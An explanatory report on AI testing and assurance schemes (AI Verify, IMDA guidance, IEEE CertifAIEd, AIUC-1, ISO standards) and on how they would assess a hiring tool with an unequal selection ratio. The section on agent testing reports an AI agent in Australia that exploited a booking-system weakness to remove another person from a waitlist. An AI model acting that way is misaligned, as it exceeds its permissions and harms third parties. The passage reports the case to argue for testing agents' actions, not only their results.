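Each check consists of an outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that the process exists. The user answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. One outcome is that the company tells its users about incidents. The process is to have procedures for this, and the evidence is a communication plan. The firm that built the clinics' letter-writing assistant could answer yes because it had a good plan, even if it had never told a clinic about a wrong letter.

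In May 2025 the foundation extended the framework to generative AI. The online version for these systems has 106 checks, including 17 on safety and only one on explainability (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Verify Testing Framework*). Explainability has so few because developers often cannot explain why a large model produced a particular sentence. The foundation has also mapped the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST (2025) has a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's Generative AI Profile.

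Developers, their compliance colleagues or outside auditors can complete the checks. A buyer who receives an AI Verify report should find out who completed them, because a "yes" is more reliable from an auditor who asked to see the plan.

### Three technical tests

The software for older kinds of AI tests three of the 11 principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, it works on models that process tables or images. The user loads the model and test data, and the software examines the model's outputs, not its internal workings.

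To assess robustness, the tester measures accuracy on the original data, adds noise to the data and measures accuracy again. If the mole software classified 92% of clean photographs correctly but only 80% of noisy ones, the clinics would have reason to worry about photographs taken on nurses' phones. But artificial noise is only a rough substitute for the flaws in a bad photograph, and a model could be accurate on one and not the other.

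For explainability, the software estimates how much each feature of the input contributes to the result. This could reveal that the mole software relies heavily on the ruler that dermatologists sometimes place beside a suspicious mole. Such a model might do well on hospital photographs but fail on those taken by nurses who don't use rulers.

The fairness test compares error rates between groups, and the system's owner chooses which rates to compare. That choice can settle the result. Suppose the clinics test the mole software on 1,000 patients with light skin and 1,000 with dark skin, who have fewer melanomas:

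| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with cancer | 100 | 20 |
| Cancers missed | 10 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| False alarms among healthy patients | 45 (5%) | 49 (5%) |
| Share of all alarms that are false | 33% | 73% |

The software finds cancer equally well in both groups and is equally likely to raise a false alarm about a healthy patient in either. But most of its alarms about patients with dark skin are wrong. AI Verify's list of fairness measures includes all three comparisons, so a supplier could choose the first two and report that the groups are treated equally. If an imperfect test has the same error rates in both groups, its alarms will be wrong more often in the group where the disease is rarer, so better engineering alone cannot make all three comparisons equal.

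The framework offers a decision tree for choosing a measure and recommends consulting affected communities where feasible. It does not require a particular measure or set a maximum difference. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* states that only unmodified reports from the toolkit count as AI Verify reports. This stops a supplier from deleting an embarrassing figure, but the supplier can still avoid producing one by choosing a different measure before the test.

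Language models need different tests, because they can phrase a correct answer in thousands of ways. The foundation offers separate software for them, Project Moonshot, which sends prompts to an application and scores the replies. In the example from the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks whether the application disclosed private data, and Moonshot converts the score into a grade from A to E.

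### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began pairing companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the results. Seventeen deployers and 16 testers took part, about half based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it.

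The applications included a chatbot for Changi Airport, a tool that screens job candidates, an assistant for investigating money laundering and a program that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital. Twelve of the 17 were for the deployer's own staff, and 12 had a person checking or approving the output.

Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, breaches of rules specific to their industry, and offensive or harmful content. Each pair chose ways to measure the risks that concerned it. For the candidate-screening tool, the testers compared selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, since a tool can treat women and ethnic minorities fairly on average and still disadvantage women from one minority. For the airport's chatbot, they counted how often it refused questions that it should have answered, since a chatbot that refuses everything is safe but useless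 to passengers.

Most tests used a few hundred cases, although two testers used tens of thousands or more. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A hospital or a bank can spare that much time, but it would be a lot for a clinic with four doctors.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of how people test AI products, but not of the quality of the 17 products.

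### Why testing the model was not enough

The participants mainly learned that a safe model does not guarantee a reliable application. An application adds documents, instructions, filters and links to other software to the model, and any of these can fail. Acceptable behaviour also varies with the setting. One tester had to write attacks specific to Malaysian religious and racial sensitivities, which a general test of the model would probably have missed.

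Ready-made tests were therefore of limited use. Testers used them in only five cases, mainly for general problems such as toxic content or insecure code. They more often wrote questions for the particular application or simulated unusual users. Thirteen of the 17 participants said getting suitable test data was a major difficulty. Even Changi General Hospital, which had years of records, needed people to annotate them first.

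The testing of the hospital's program shows what a good product test can involve. The program reads reports of examinations such as colonoscopies, extracts the key facts and recommends when the patient should return. To the obvious test of comparing the final recommendation with a doctor's, the testing firm, Softserve, added two more. It compared the extracted facts with a correct list, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see what recommendation should follow.

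The extra tests can locate a fault. If the program reads "three polyps" as "two" and recommends the wrong date, the fault is in the extraction. If it counts the polyps correctly and still gets the date wrong, the fault is in a later step. The tests can also catch cases where the program misreads the report but happens to recommend the right date, which a test of the final output alone would count as a pass.

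The same case showed that general-purpose scores can mislead. A standard measure of summary quality may give every fact equal weight, so a summary that gets nine facts out of ten right scores well. If the wrong fact is the number of polyps, a doctor may consider the whole summary worthless. Even a common term such as "faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports a statement or only that the source does not contradict it. A letter that invents a follow-up appointment could be faithful in the second sense but not the first.

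### The testing guidance of 2026

IMDA turned these lessons into voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published in January after consultation with more than 60 companies. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat the safeguards. The organisation chooses the relevant risks and sets its thresholds, then tests the application and compares the results with those thresholds.

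Like NIST and ISO, IMDA sets no universal pass mark and lets the organisation that wants to launch the product choose its own. But a pass mark set before the test and shown to the buyer is better than a supplier's assurance that the results were satisfactory.

The guidance also suggests using at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size can find common faults but not rare ones. If the clinics check 50 letters and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 200 letters, it could be as high as about 1.5%.

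IMDA warns that rare failures need far more testing, but the figure it gives is too low. It repeats a claim from the pilot report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, that about 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If each prompt has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. This larger number strengthens IMDA's point that brute-force testing is impractical, and a supplier who relies on the published figure will be far too confident.

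The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Participants agree terms with a tester and, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, complete the tests and a case study within three months. The public can read the case study but not the results. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) adds that participants should not expect regulatory certainty, even if a regulator takes part. Participation therefore shows that a supplier let an outsider test its product, but not how well the product performed.

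### Testing what an agent did on the way

AI agents need further tests because they can reach the right result in the wrong way. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have counted this as a success.

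IMDA published a separate starter kit for agents in October 2026. Testers examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. If the clinics' assistant could also book appointments, a tester would need to see which patients' records it had opened while booking one.

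### Accrediting the testers

On the same day, the foundation named the first five firms in its accreditation programme for AI testers: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the programme as reportedly the first of its kind in Asia. The foundation evaluates each firm's technical competence, operations and finances. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specified kinds of testing, so a firm that is good at attacking chatbots may not be accredited to test for bias in hiring.

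AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* presents accreditation as a way to give users more confidence in the AI systems that accredited firms have tested. Accreditation is a reason to trust the test, but a buyer still needs the report, because an accredited firm can test a product competently and find that it is bad.

The foundation is also close to the firms it accredits. All five, counting PwC as one firm, were testers in the 2025 pilot, and a Resaro executive used the pilot report to recommend formal accreditation. Resaro is also one of the foundation's premier members, alongside companies such as Google and Microsoft. These ties do not show favouritism, since firms with testing experience are the most likely to qualify, but they make it important that firms without such ties can be accredited and that the foundation publishes its reasons if it withdraws a firm's accreditation.

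### IEEE CertifAIEd

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association best known for technical standards such as Wi-Fi, offers a certificate for the ethical properties of an AI system. IEEE uses four sets of criteria:

- **Transparency:** the values built into a design, and openness about the choices its makers made.
- **Accountability:** the responsibility of people and organisations for what a system does, even when it learns.
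- **Algorithmic bias:** the prevention of systematic errors that lead to unfair results.
- **Privacy:** respect for people's private lives.

Accuracy is not one of the four. The letter-writing assistant could have a transparent design, treat all patients alike and protect their data, yet still give many of them the wrong date.

Before the assessment, assessors carry out ethics profiling, in which they determine the system's ethical risks and the relevant criteria. They then compare the system with those criteria and examine the evidence. Under IEEE's scheme, a system that conforms can receive a certificate and a mark. According to an IEEE flyer, authorised assessors can carry out an assessment themselves or support a separate certifier, so a buyer should check whether a product has a certificate or only an assessment.

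The method is based on what IEEE calls drivers and inhibitors, factors that help or hinder an ethical quality. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) applies it to harmful bias. For the clinics' assistant, a driver might be regular tests of letters to patients who speak little English, and an inhibitor might be a contract that pays the supplier only for speed. Breaking a vague quality into factors gives the assessor something to look for, but many of the factors concern the organisation rather than the letters.

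*The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics* illustrates the procedure with the City of Vienna, the best-known public example. An institution gives a trusted authority detailed information about a specific system and receives a certificate if the system meets the criteria. The certificate covers only that system.

Unlike ISO, IEEE publishes these specifications for free. Its promotional material deserves more caution. CertifAIEd is not a harmonised standard, so it creates no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, although IEEE says in an article for developers that certification lets organisations "demonstrate proactive compliance" with expectations such as the Act's. IEEE also has an interest in the scheme's growth, and it promises training institutions "revenue growth" from teaching it.

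### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 covers a narrower subject and has stricter requirements for repeated testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents that businesses buy. Its requirements fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Some concern policies, such as a plan for responding when an agent harms a customer. Others call for outside testers to attack the agent, try to make it invent facts, and check whether it misuses its tools.

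The certificate lasts a year, but the technical tests must take place at least every three months, far more often than the annual visits under a management-system certificate. A frequently updated product can still change between tests.

Certification is also a route to insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and voice agents, was among the first companies to obtain both certification and insurance, in early 2026. Insurers in other industries have long inspected boilers and tested electrical goods because they would have to pay for the fires. An insurer has more reason than an ordinary certifier to make the tests hard, because it loses money if it covers bad products, while the certifier earns its fee whether or not the product later fails.

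The strength of that reason depends on who pays the claims. If a company designs the standard and arranges policies but other insurers carry most of the losses, it gains from each additional customer and loses less from each failure. The policy's limits and exclusions matter too. Insurance is also a poor guide to harms that rarely lead to claims. If the assistant sends a patient to the clinic on the wrong day, the patient will probably lose a morning's pay but not sue.

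The three schemes give a buyer quite different things:

| | AI Verify | IEEE CertifAIEd | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | Processes and, with the software, the model or application | An AI system against ethical criteria | An AI agent and its supplier's safeguards |
| Who checks | The supplier or an outside tester | Authorised assessors and certifiers | Outside auditors and testers |
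| What results | A report | A certificate and mark | A certificate, with access to insurance |
| When to test again | The owner decides, with IMDA's guidance | Depends on the certificate's terms | At least every three months |
| What follows from falling short | Nothing official | No certificate | No certificate, and possibly no insurance |

### ISO/IEC 25059: shared names for qualities

The schemes also use different words for similar qualities. An agent that stops working when a customer misspells a name has a problem of "robustness" in AI Verify and probably of "reliability" in AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, offers a common vocabulary. It adapts an older quality model for software to AI systems, adding or changing characteristics such as these:

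| Characteristic | What it means | A question about the letter-writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | How far the system gives correct results | How many letters contain a wrong date? |
| Functional adaptability | How well it learns from new data or earlier results | Does it stop repeating a mistake that staff have corrected? |
| Robustness | How well it stays correct in difficult conditions | Can it read notes full of abbreviations? |
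| User controllability | Whether a user can step in, in time | Can a receptionist change a letter before it goes out? |
| Intervenability | Whether an operator can step in to prevent harm | Can the supplier stop all letters after a fault? |
| Transparency | Whether people get suitable information about the system | Do staff know which notes it used? |

ISO/IEC 25059 recognises that AI systems, unlike most ordinary software, cannot be expected to give correct results in every case, so somebody has to measure how correct they are. The standard names what to measure but leaves the method and the acceptable limit to others. A supplier therefore cannot usefully claim to have "passed" it. It helps a buyer and a tester who both use it to tell whether they are discussing the same quality.

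### How long a result stays valid

IMDA calls tests before release "only a snapshot", and four things can make the picture misleading.

Most obviously, the product may be updated. The firm behind the clinics' assistant may change its instructions, its filters or the documents it consults, and the company that supplies the underlying model may replace that model. AI Verify checks whether the owner has a way to decide when changes in code, inputs or outputs call for a new review of robustness. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change and using a smaller selection for routine reviews. Small selections save money but can easily miss a decline. If the assistant made four mistakes in 200 letters before an update and seven in 200 afterwards, the difference could well be due to chance.

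Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because its questions and answers can end up in the data that developers use to train the next model, which may then reproduce the answers without having the skill. Project Moonshot is open to everyone, which makes its tests convenient for small companies but exposes them to this problem. Keeping a test secret protects it but prevents outsiders from checking whether it was fair, and some testers in the pilot were reluctant to reveal their methods. A sensible compromise is to publish the method with a few examples and keep the remaining questions private.

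A good test result may not hold in a new setting, even if the product stays the same. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) notes that results from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, may not predict behaviour in other contexts. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, by Singapore's AI safety institute, adds that a model that ranks high on a public leaderboard can fail once a company connects it to specialist data or uses it for long conversations. For example, an assistant that writes excellent letters for a dermatology clinic may not know how a maternity ward schedules appointments.

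Evaluators also disagree, including automated ones. Testers in most of the pilot's cases used a language model as a judge, because people cannot read tens of thousands of answers. IMDA warns that such judges can score longer answers higher and rate the same text differently. Suppose 40 of 1,000 letters (4%) contain a serious mistake, and the clinics will accept no more than 5%. One judge flags 36 of the bad letters and 48 good ones, for a measured error rate of 8.4%. Another flags only 24 bad letters and ten good ones, for a rate of 3.4%. The assistant fails with the first judge and passes with the second, even though the second missed 16 of the 40 bad letters.

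Experts would see the difference if they read a sample of the letters the judge passed as well as the ones it flagged. The experts will not always agree with one another either, so they should mark the sample separately and then compare their marks. In three of the pilot's cases, testers also struggled because the application gave different answers to the same question, so IMDA recommends repeating tests and reporting the range of results.

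A test report that a buyer can rely on therefore has to name the version of the product and the underlying model, the date, the kind of data, the judge and the threshold. The clinics could write into their contract that a change to the product version or the underlying model triggers a new test at the supplier's expense. They could also keep 200 of their own past cases, with correct letters written by staff, and never show them to the supplier. Running each new version on those cases would take a few hours and show how well it works for the clinics' own patients, which no certificate could show.

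## One hiring tool assessed under each document

An employer that buys hiring software can test it on its own applicants. Suppose a company with 12 employees sells software that uses a large developer's language model to score CVs and rank job applicants. An employer with offices in Rotterdam and New York buys it and interviews the applicants with the highest scores. In a year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software shortlists 300 men and 210 women.

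The selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, so the selection-rate ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.70. If women had been selected at the men's rate, another 90 would have had an interview. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because software that treated both groups alike would produce one this wide only about four times in a million.

The ratio does not show the cause. The model may mark down CVs with women's names, or the vendor's instructions may penalise career breaks, which more women than men take to look after children. Or the employer may have asked for a forklift licence that few local women hold.

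The employer's cut-off affects the ratio too. Suppose the scores of men and women form bell curves of the same width, with the women's slightly lower. A strict cut-off that let through 100 men would let through about 59 women, a ratio of 0.59. A loose one that let through 600 men would let through about 489 women, a ratio of 0.81. A vendor's ratio is therefore of little use to an employer without the cut-off used to calculate it.

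### The four-fifths rule

The usual benchmark for this ratio comes from US employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disproportionately excludes a group (EEOC, 2024). The employer would have had to shortlist 240 women to reach a ratio of 0.80.

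The rule serves as a warning and has several exceptions. An employer that shortlisted six of 20 men and four of 20 women would have a ratio of 0.67, but the numbers would be too small to show much. A large employer could have a ratio of 0.85 and still face questions if the difference was both statistically and practically significant. The agencies look first at the whole hiring process. If the employer finally hired 30 men and 27 women, the overall ratio would be 0.90, and the agencies would usually not pursue the ratio of 0.70 at the shortlisting stage, though their policy does not bind the courts.

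Adverse impact is not automatically illegal either. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on AI hiring tools, explains that an employer can defend a selection method by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The next question is whether another method would work about as well and exclude fewer people. The employer may be liable even if a vendor designed the tool and wrongly told the employer that it had no adverse impact.

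The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC has since approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a 2–1 vote on 8 December. According to the National Law Review, the government's July schedule had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not alter how other agencies apply the guidelines.

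Title VII has not changed, so rejected applicants can still sue over unequal results. The Justice Department wants to make such claims harder to win. In its view, a claimant must prove that the particular hiring practice caused the gap and identify an equally effective practice that would reduce it. The employer would only have to show that its own practice was reasonable, useful or served a valid business purpose. Experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact. This advice is sensible because the courts may not accept the department's view and a later administration could abandon it.

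### Principles, questionnaires and the NIST framework

Under the OECD AI Principles, the vendor should respect fairness, but nobody has to calculate the ratio or answer for it. If the vendor files a report under the Hiroshima framework, it can describe its work on bias without giving the ratio.

With ALTAI, the vendor's own team would answer questions about bias. It could truthfully report that it had tested for bias and considered several definitions of fairness, then give itself 3 out of 4 on that requirement, even though the ratio would still be 0.70. The employer might see only the diagram of scores.

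A HUDERIA assessment would focus more on the 90 women. The team would rate how serious the loss of an interview is, how many people it affects and whether they can recover from it. A woman with ten other applications may recover quickly. But if most employers in her city use the same software, she may miss all ten interviews for the same reason. The vendor should therefore count applicants to all its customers when it rates the scope of the harm. HUDERIA has no limit that makes 0.70 a failure, but the team would have to choose measures to deal with it.

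Both the vendor and the employer could use the NIST framework to evaluate fairness, record the ratio and decide how to respond. The employer could have a recruiter read every application just below the cut-off, stop using the software, or accept the gap and write down its reasons. All three are consistent with the framework, although the written reasons could later help a claimant in court.

### A certified vendor with a ratio of 0.70

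Now suppose that the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and that its scope includes the ranking software. The ratio could still be 0.70, and there are at least three ways this could happen:

- The vendor set its own minimum at 0.65, so the software met it.
- The vendor set the minimum at 0.80 but tested the software with another customer's loose cut-off, which gave 0.81.
- The vendor set the minimum at 0.80, measured 0.70 and released the software anyway.

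The vendor has clearly broken its own rule only in the third case, and even then it could keep its certificate by correcting the problem. In the first case, an auditor would have no figure to justify overruling the vendor's choice, as with the mole software's 15% limit.

In the second case, the certificate may still help the employer, because a certified vendor should have a procedure for investigating complaints. The certificate looks the same in all three cases, so the employer has to ask which minimum the vendor chose and which cut-off it used in the test.

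### The AI Act and the code for model developers

The EU AI Act has more force for the Rotterdam office. Annex III lists employment as a high-risk area, and Dhiman notes that the classification depends on a system's intended purpose rather than on measured harm. Software for ranking applicants would therefore be in a high-risk area whether its ratio were 1.00 or 0.70.

From 2 December 2027 the vendor, as provider, will have to look for bias in its data, reduce the risk of discrimination and tell employers where the software performs badly. It will assess its own compliance. The Act does not set a minimum ratio, so a ratio of 0.70 is not automatically a breach. A market surveillance authority could still decide that the vendor had done too little about a gap it knew about, order it to correct the software and fine it.

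Following EN 18286 would not settle whether 0.70 is acceptable, because that standard covers the vendor's quality management and not the software's results.

The code of practice for general-purpose models applies to the language model's developer, which probably never sees the employer's shortlist. Unequal hiring is not among the four risks that the developer must always assess, so the vendor has to find out how the model behaves when given the vendor's instructions and the employer's criteria.

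### Three kinds of product test

An AI Verify assessment could include the ratio, but the owner chooses the measure of fairness. Suppose recruiters consider 400 of the men and 280 of the women qualified, and the software shortlists 60% of the qualified applicants in each group. The vendor could choose this measure and report equal treatment, although the overall ratio is still 0.70. This measure relies on the recruiters' judgment of who is qualified, so if they undervalue experience from part-time work, it will not detect that bias.

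IEEE CertifAIEd has criteria for algorithmic bias, so an authorised assessor would have to consider whether the gap is justified. The assessor could refuse a certificate, but two assessors might disagree about whether 0.70 justifies refusal. AIUC-1 is for AI agents, so it fits this product less well. If the software also contacted applicants and booked interviews, outside testers could examine those actions every three months. The employer should still check whether the testers compared selection rates and whether the associated insurance covers discrimination claims.

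### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York office is subject to Local Law 144, which requires this ratio. The law covers automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive. An employer must have an independent auditor examine each covered tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

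*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish 0.70, keep using the software and still comply. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) lists penalties of $500 to $1,500 for violations. A published 0.70 could cost the employer more than that if it led a rejected applicant to sue under Title VII.

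The published ratio may also differ from the ratio in the employer's shortlisting. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. With the bell curves described earlier, about 556 men and 444 women would score above it, giving a ratio of about 0.80. The employer could publish that figure while shortlisting women at 0.70 times the rate for men.

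The audits take their race and sex categories from an annual workforce report that large companies had to file with the federal government. The EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to end that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). New York City can keep the same categories, but it may need to write them into its own rules.

### How far employers complied

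Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

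Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. At least one ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. These low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. None came from comparing men and women alone, so the invented employer's 0.70 would have stood out.

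Many of the published ratios are less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked information on sex or race for some applicants. Suppose another 300 people applied to the invented employer without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be between 210 out of 1,300, if the software rejected them all, and 510 out of 1,300, if it shortlisted them all. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.31. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 in the worst case. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% were below 0.80.

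The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, or use test data if there are too few real applicants. An employer can therefore publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function, so the results cannot show how the software treats anyone.

The city has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement, which covered July 2023 to June 2025 according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA. They criticised how the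 department handled complaints and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The city has promised to enforce the law more actively.

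### The outcome in one table

| Document | What the assessor examines | Who checks, and who pays | What evidence results, and who sees it | What happens at 0.70 | Help in judging this software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Nothing specific; fairness is an aim | Nobody | None, unless the vendor reports its practices | No failure; criticism at most | Very little |
| ALTAI | The vendor's answers about bias | The vendor, at its own cost | Scores from 0 to 4; the vendor may keep them private | No failure; the vendor chooses its score | Little without supporting documents |
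| HUDERIA | Harm to applicants | The project team, at its own cost | A list of harms and measures; publication is optional | No set limit; the team plans a response | Some, if the team shares its reasoning |
| NIST framework | The software's risks where the employer uses it | The vendor, the employer or both, at their own cost | Test records, usually private | No set limit; the user may reduce or accept the risk | Considerable, if the vendor shares its results |
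| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor's management system | A certification body; the vendor pays | A certificate for customers; audit details are usually private | A nonconformity only if the vendor broke a requirement, such as its own limit | Some, about how the vendor handles problems |
| EU AI Act and EN 18286 | The software and the vendor's quality management | The vendor, at its own cost; an authority may check later | Technical documents for authorities; instructions for the employer | No set limit; from December 2027 an authority can order changes or impose a fine | Some, through the instructions |
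| EU code of practice | The underlying language model | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office supervises | Model information for the vendor; reports to the AI Office | The code does not cover the employer's ratio | Little |
| AI Verify | The vendor's processes and the software's outputs | The vendor or an outside tester; usually the vendor pays | A report, which the vendor can share | The vendor sets the limit | Considerable, if the report gives selection rates |
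| IEEE CertifAIEd | The software against ethical criteria | Authorised assessors; usually the vendor pays | A certificate and mark | The assessor decides whether the gap is acceptable | Some; the findings matter more than the mark |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards | Outside auditors and testers; usually the vendor pays | A certificate and access to insurance | Depends on whether the tests cover selection rates | Little for software that only ranks |
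| Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and race | An independent auditor, whom the employer or vendor hires | A public summary | No failure; penalties are for missing audits or notices | Considerable, if the data come from similar use |

### What the employer can ask the vendor for

The employer's best source of evidence is its own applicants, but it needs the vendor's help to interpret the result. It could reasonably ask for:

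- the number of applicants and the number shortlisted in each group, including people whose sex or race is unknown, at the cut-off the employer plans to use;
- the source of the test data, the jobs and dates they cover, and the version of the software and language model;
- the limit the vendor set before testing, and whether it used the four-fifths rule, a test of statistical significance or both;
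- evidence that applicants with higher scores do better in this particular job;
- the results of running the same CVs with men's and women's names exchanged;
- the other versions the vendor tried, with their selection rates and accuracy.

The name test is easy to run, but it only shows whether the model's scores change with the sex that a name suggests. A model that passes the test may still penalise career breaks.

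The evidence on job performance is probably the hardest to obtain, because the employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. A vendor with 12 employees may have no study of job performance, but it could still show that the software's criteria match the tasks in the job. The employer could start with a trial in which recruiters read every application without seeing the scores. If the recruiters repeatedly chose good candidates whom the software had ranked low, the employer would have a reason not to buy it.

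The employer's contract should require new tests after updates, as the clinics' contract could. It should also let the employer export the scores, which it needs to calculate the effect of a different cut-off.

If the first result is 0.70, the request for other versions is the most useful. Suppose the vendor removes the penalty for career breaks, and the software then shortlists 275 men and 235 women. The shortlist is the same size, the ratio rises to 0.85, and recruiters find the candidates just as good. The EEOC's 2023 guidance, which the agency has since taken off its website, warned that rejecting a less discriminatory version during development could lead to liability. Under the Justice Department's narrower view, a claimant still needs an equally effective alternative, which the vendor would already have built in this example.

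Adding 30 women to the original shortlist because they are women would also raise the ratio to 0.80, but it would be legally much riskier. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that an employer is in "unlawful territory" if demographic data motivate its decisions even in part. An employer that changes a criterion for everyone should record why the old one was unnecessary for the job, so that it can answer complaints from rejected men or women.

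## Where the documents overlap and what they leave out

If the hiring-software vendor used the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, it would have to assess the same risks three times or find a way to assess them once for all three. Dhiman finds that these three documents have five subjects in common, and most of the other documents cover at least some of those subjects.

| Shared subject | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
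|---|---|---|---|
| Attention throughout a system's life | Repeated mapping, measuring and managing | Monitoring, audits and correction | Monitoring after sale |
| Risk management | Map, Measure and Manage | Risk and impact assessments | Article 9 |
| Documentation and transparency | One of the seven characteristics | Controlled documents and the Statement of Applicability | Articles 11 to 13 |
| Human oversight and accountability | Govern, and Map 3.5 | Duties of top management | Article 14 |
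| Suppliers and other third parties | Govern 6 | Three controls on suppliers and customers | Duties along the supply chain |

Documents that cover the same subject can require an organisation to do different things. On oversight, ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor's top management to assign responsibilities, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the software to let a recruiter overrule a score. A vendor could meet the first requirement with software that doesn't let recruiters change its scores.

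### Matching one document to another

A crosswalk is a table that lists the provisions of one document beside passages on the same subject in another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* collects crosswalks between the NIST framework and other texts, including ISO standards, AI Verify, Japanese guidelines for business and a Korean guidebook. NIST wrote some of the tables, and Microsoft, Singapore's IMDA and an American standards committee supplied others.

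NIST staff review each table before posting it. The rules require a table to reflect the NIST framework accurately but set no such requirement for the other document. NIST also warns that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. The rules also call for the other document to be free online, yet the list includes ISO standards that readers normally have to buy. A small company may therefore have to pay for a standard before it can check whether a match is sound.

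Some tables comparing the documents match little more than similar wording. NIST's *Crosswalk*, an early draft, lists the seven NIST characteristics beside similar terms in the OECD principles, the proposed AI Act and two US government documents. It matches the phrase "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values", from an executive order, to both privacy and fairness. Such a table helps a reader find the right passage, but it does not explain what the passage requires.

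Other tables match provisions of very different sizes. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify* matches a single NIST category, Measure 2, to checks under all 11 AI Verify principles. A company that has done half of Measure 2 cannot tell from the table which AI Verify checks it has covered.

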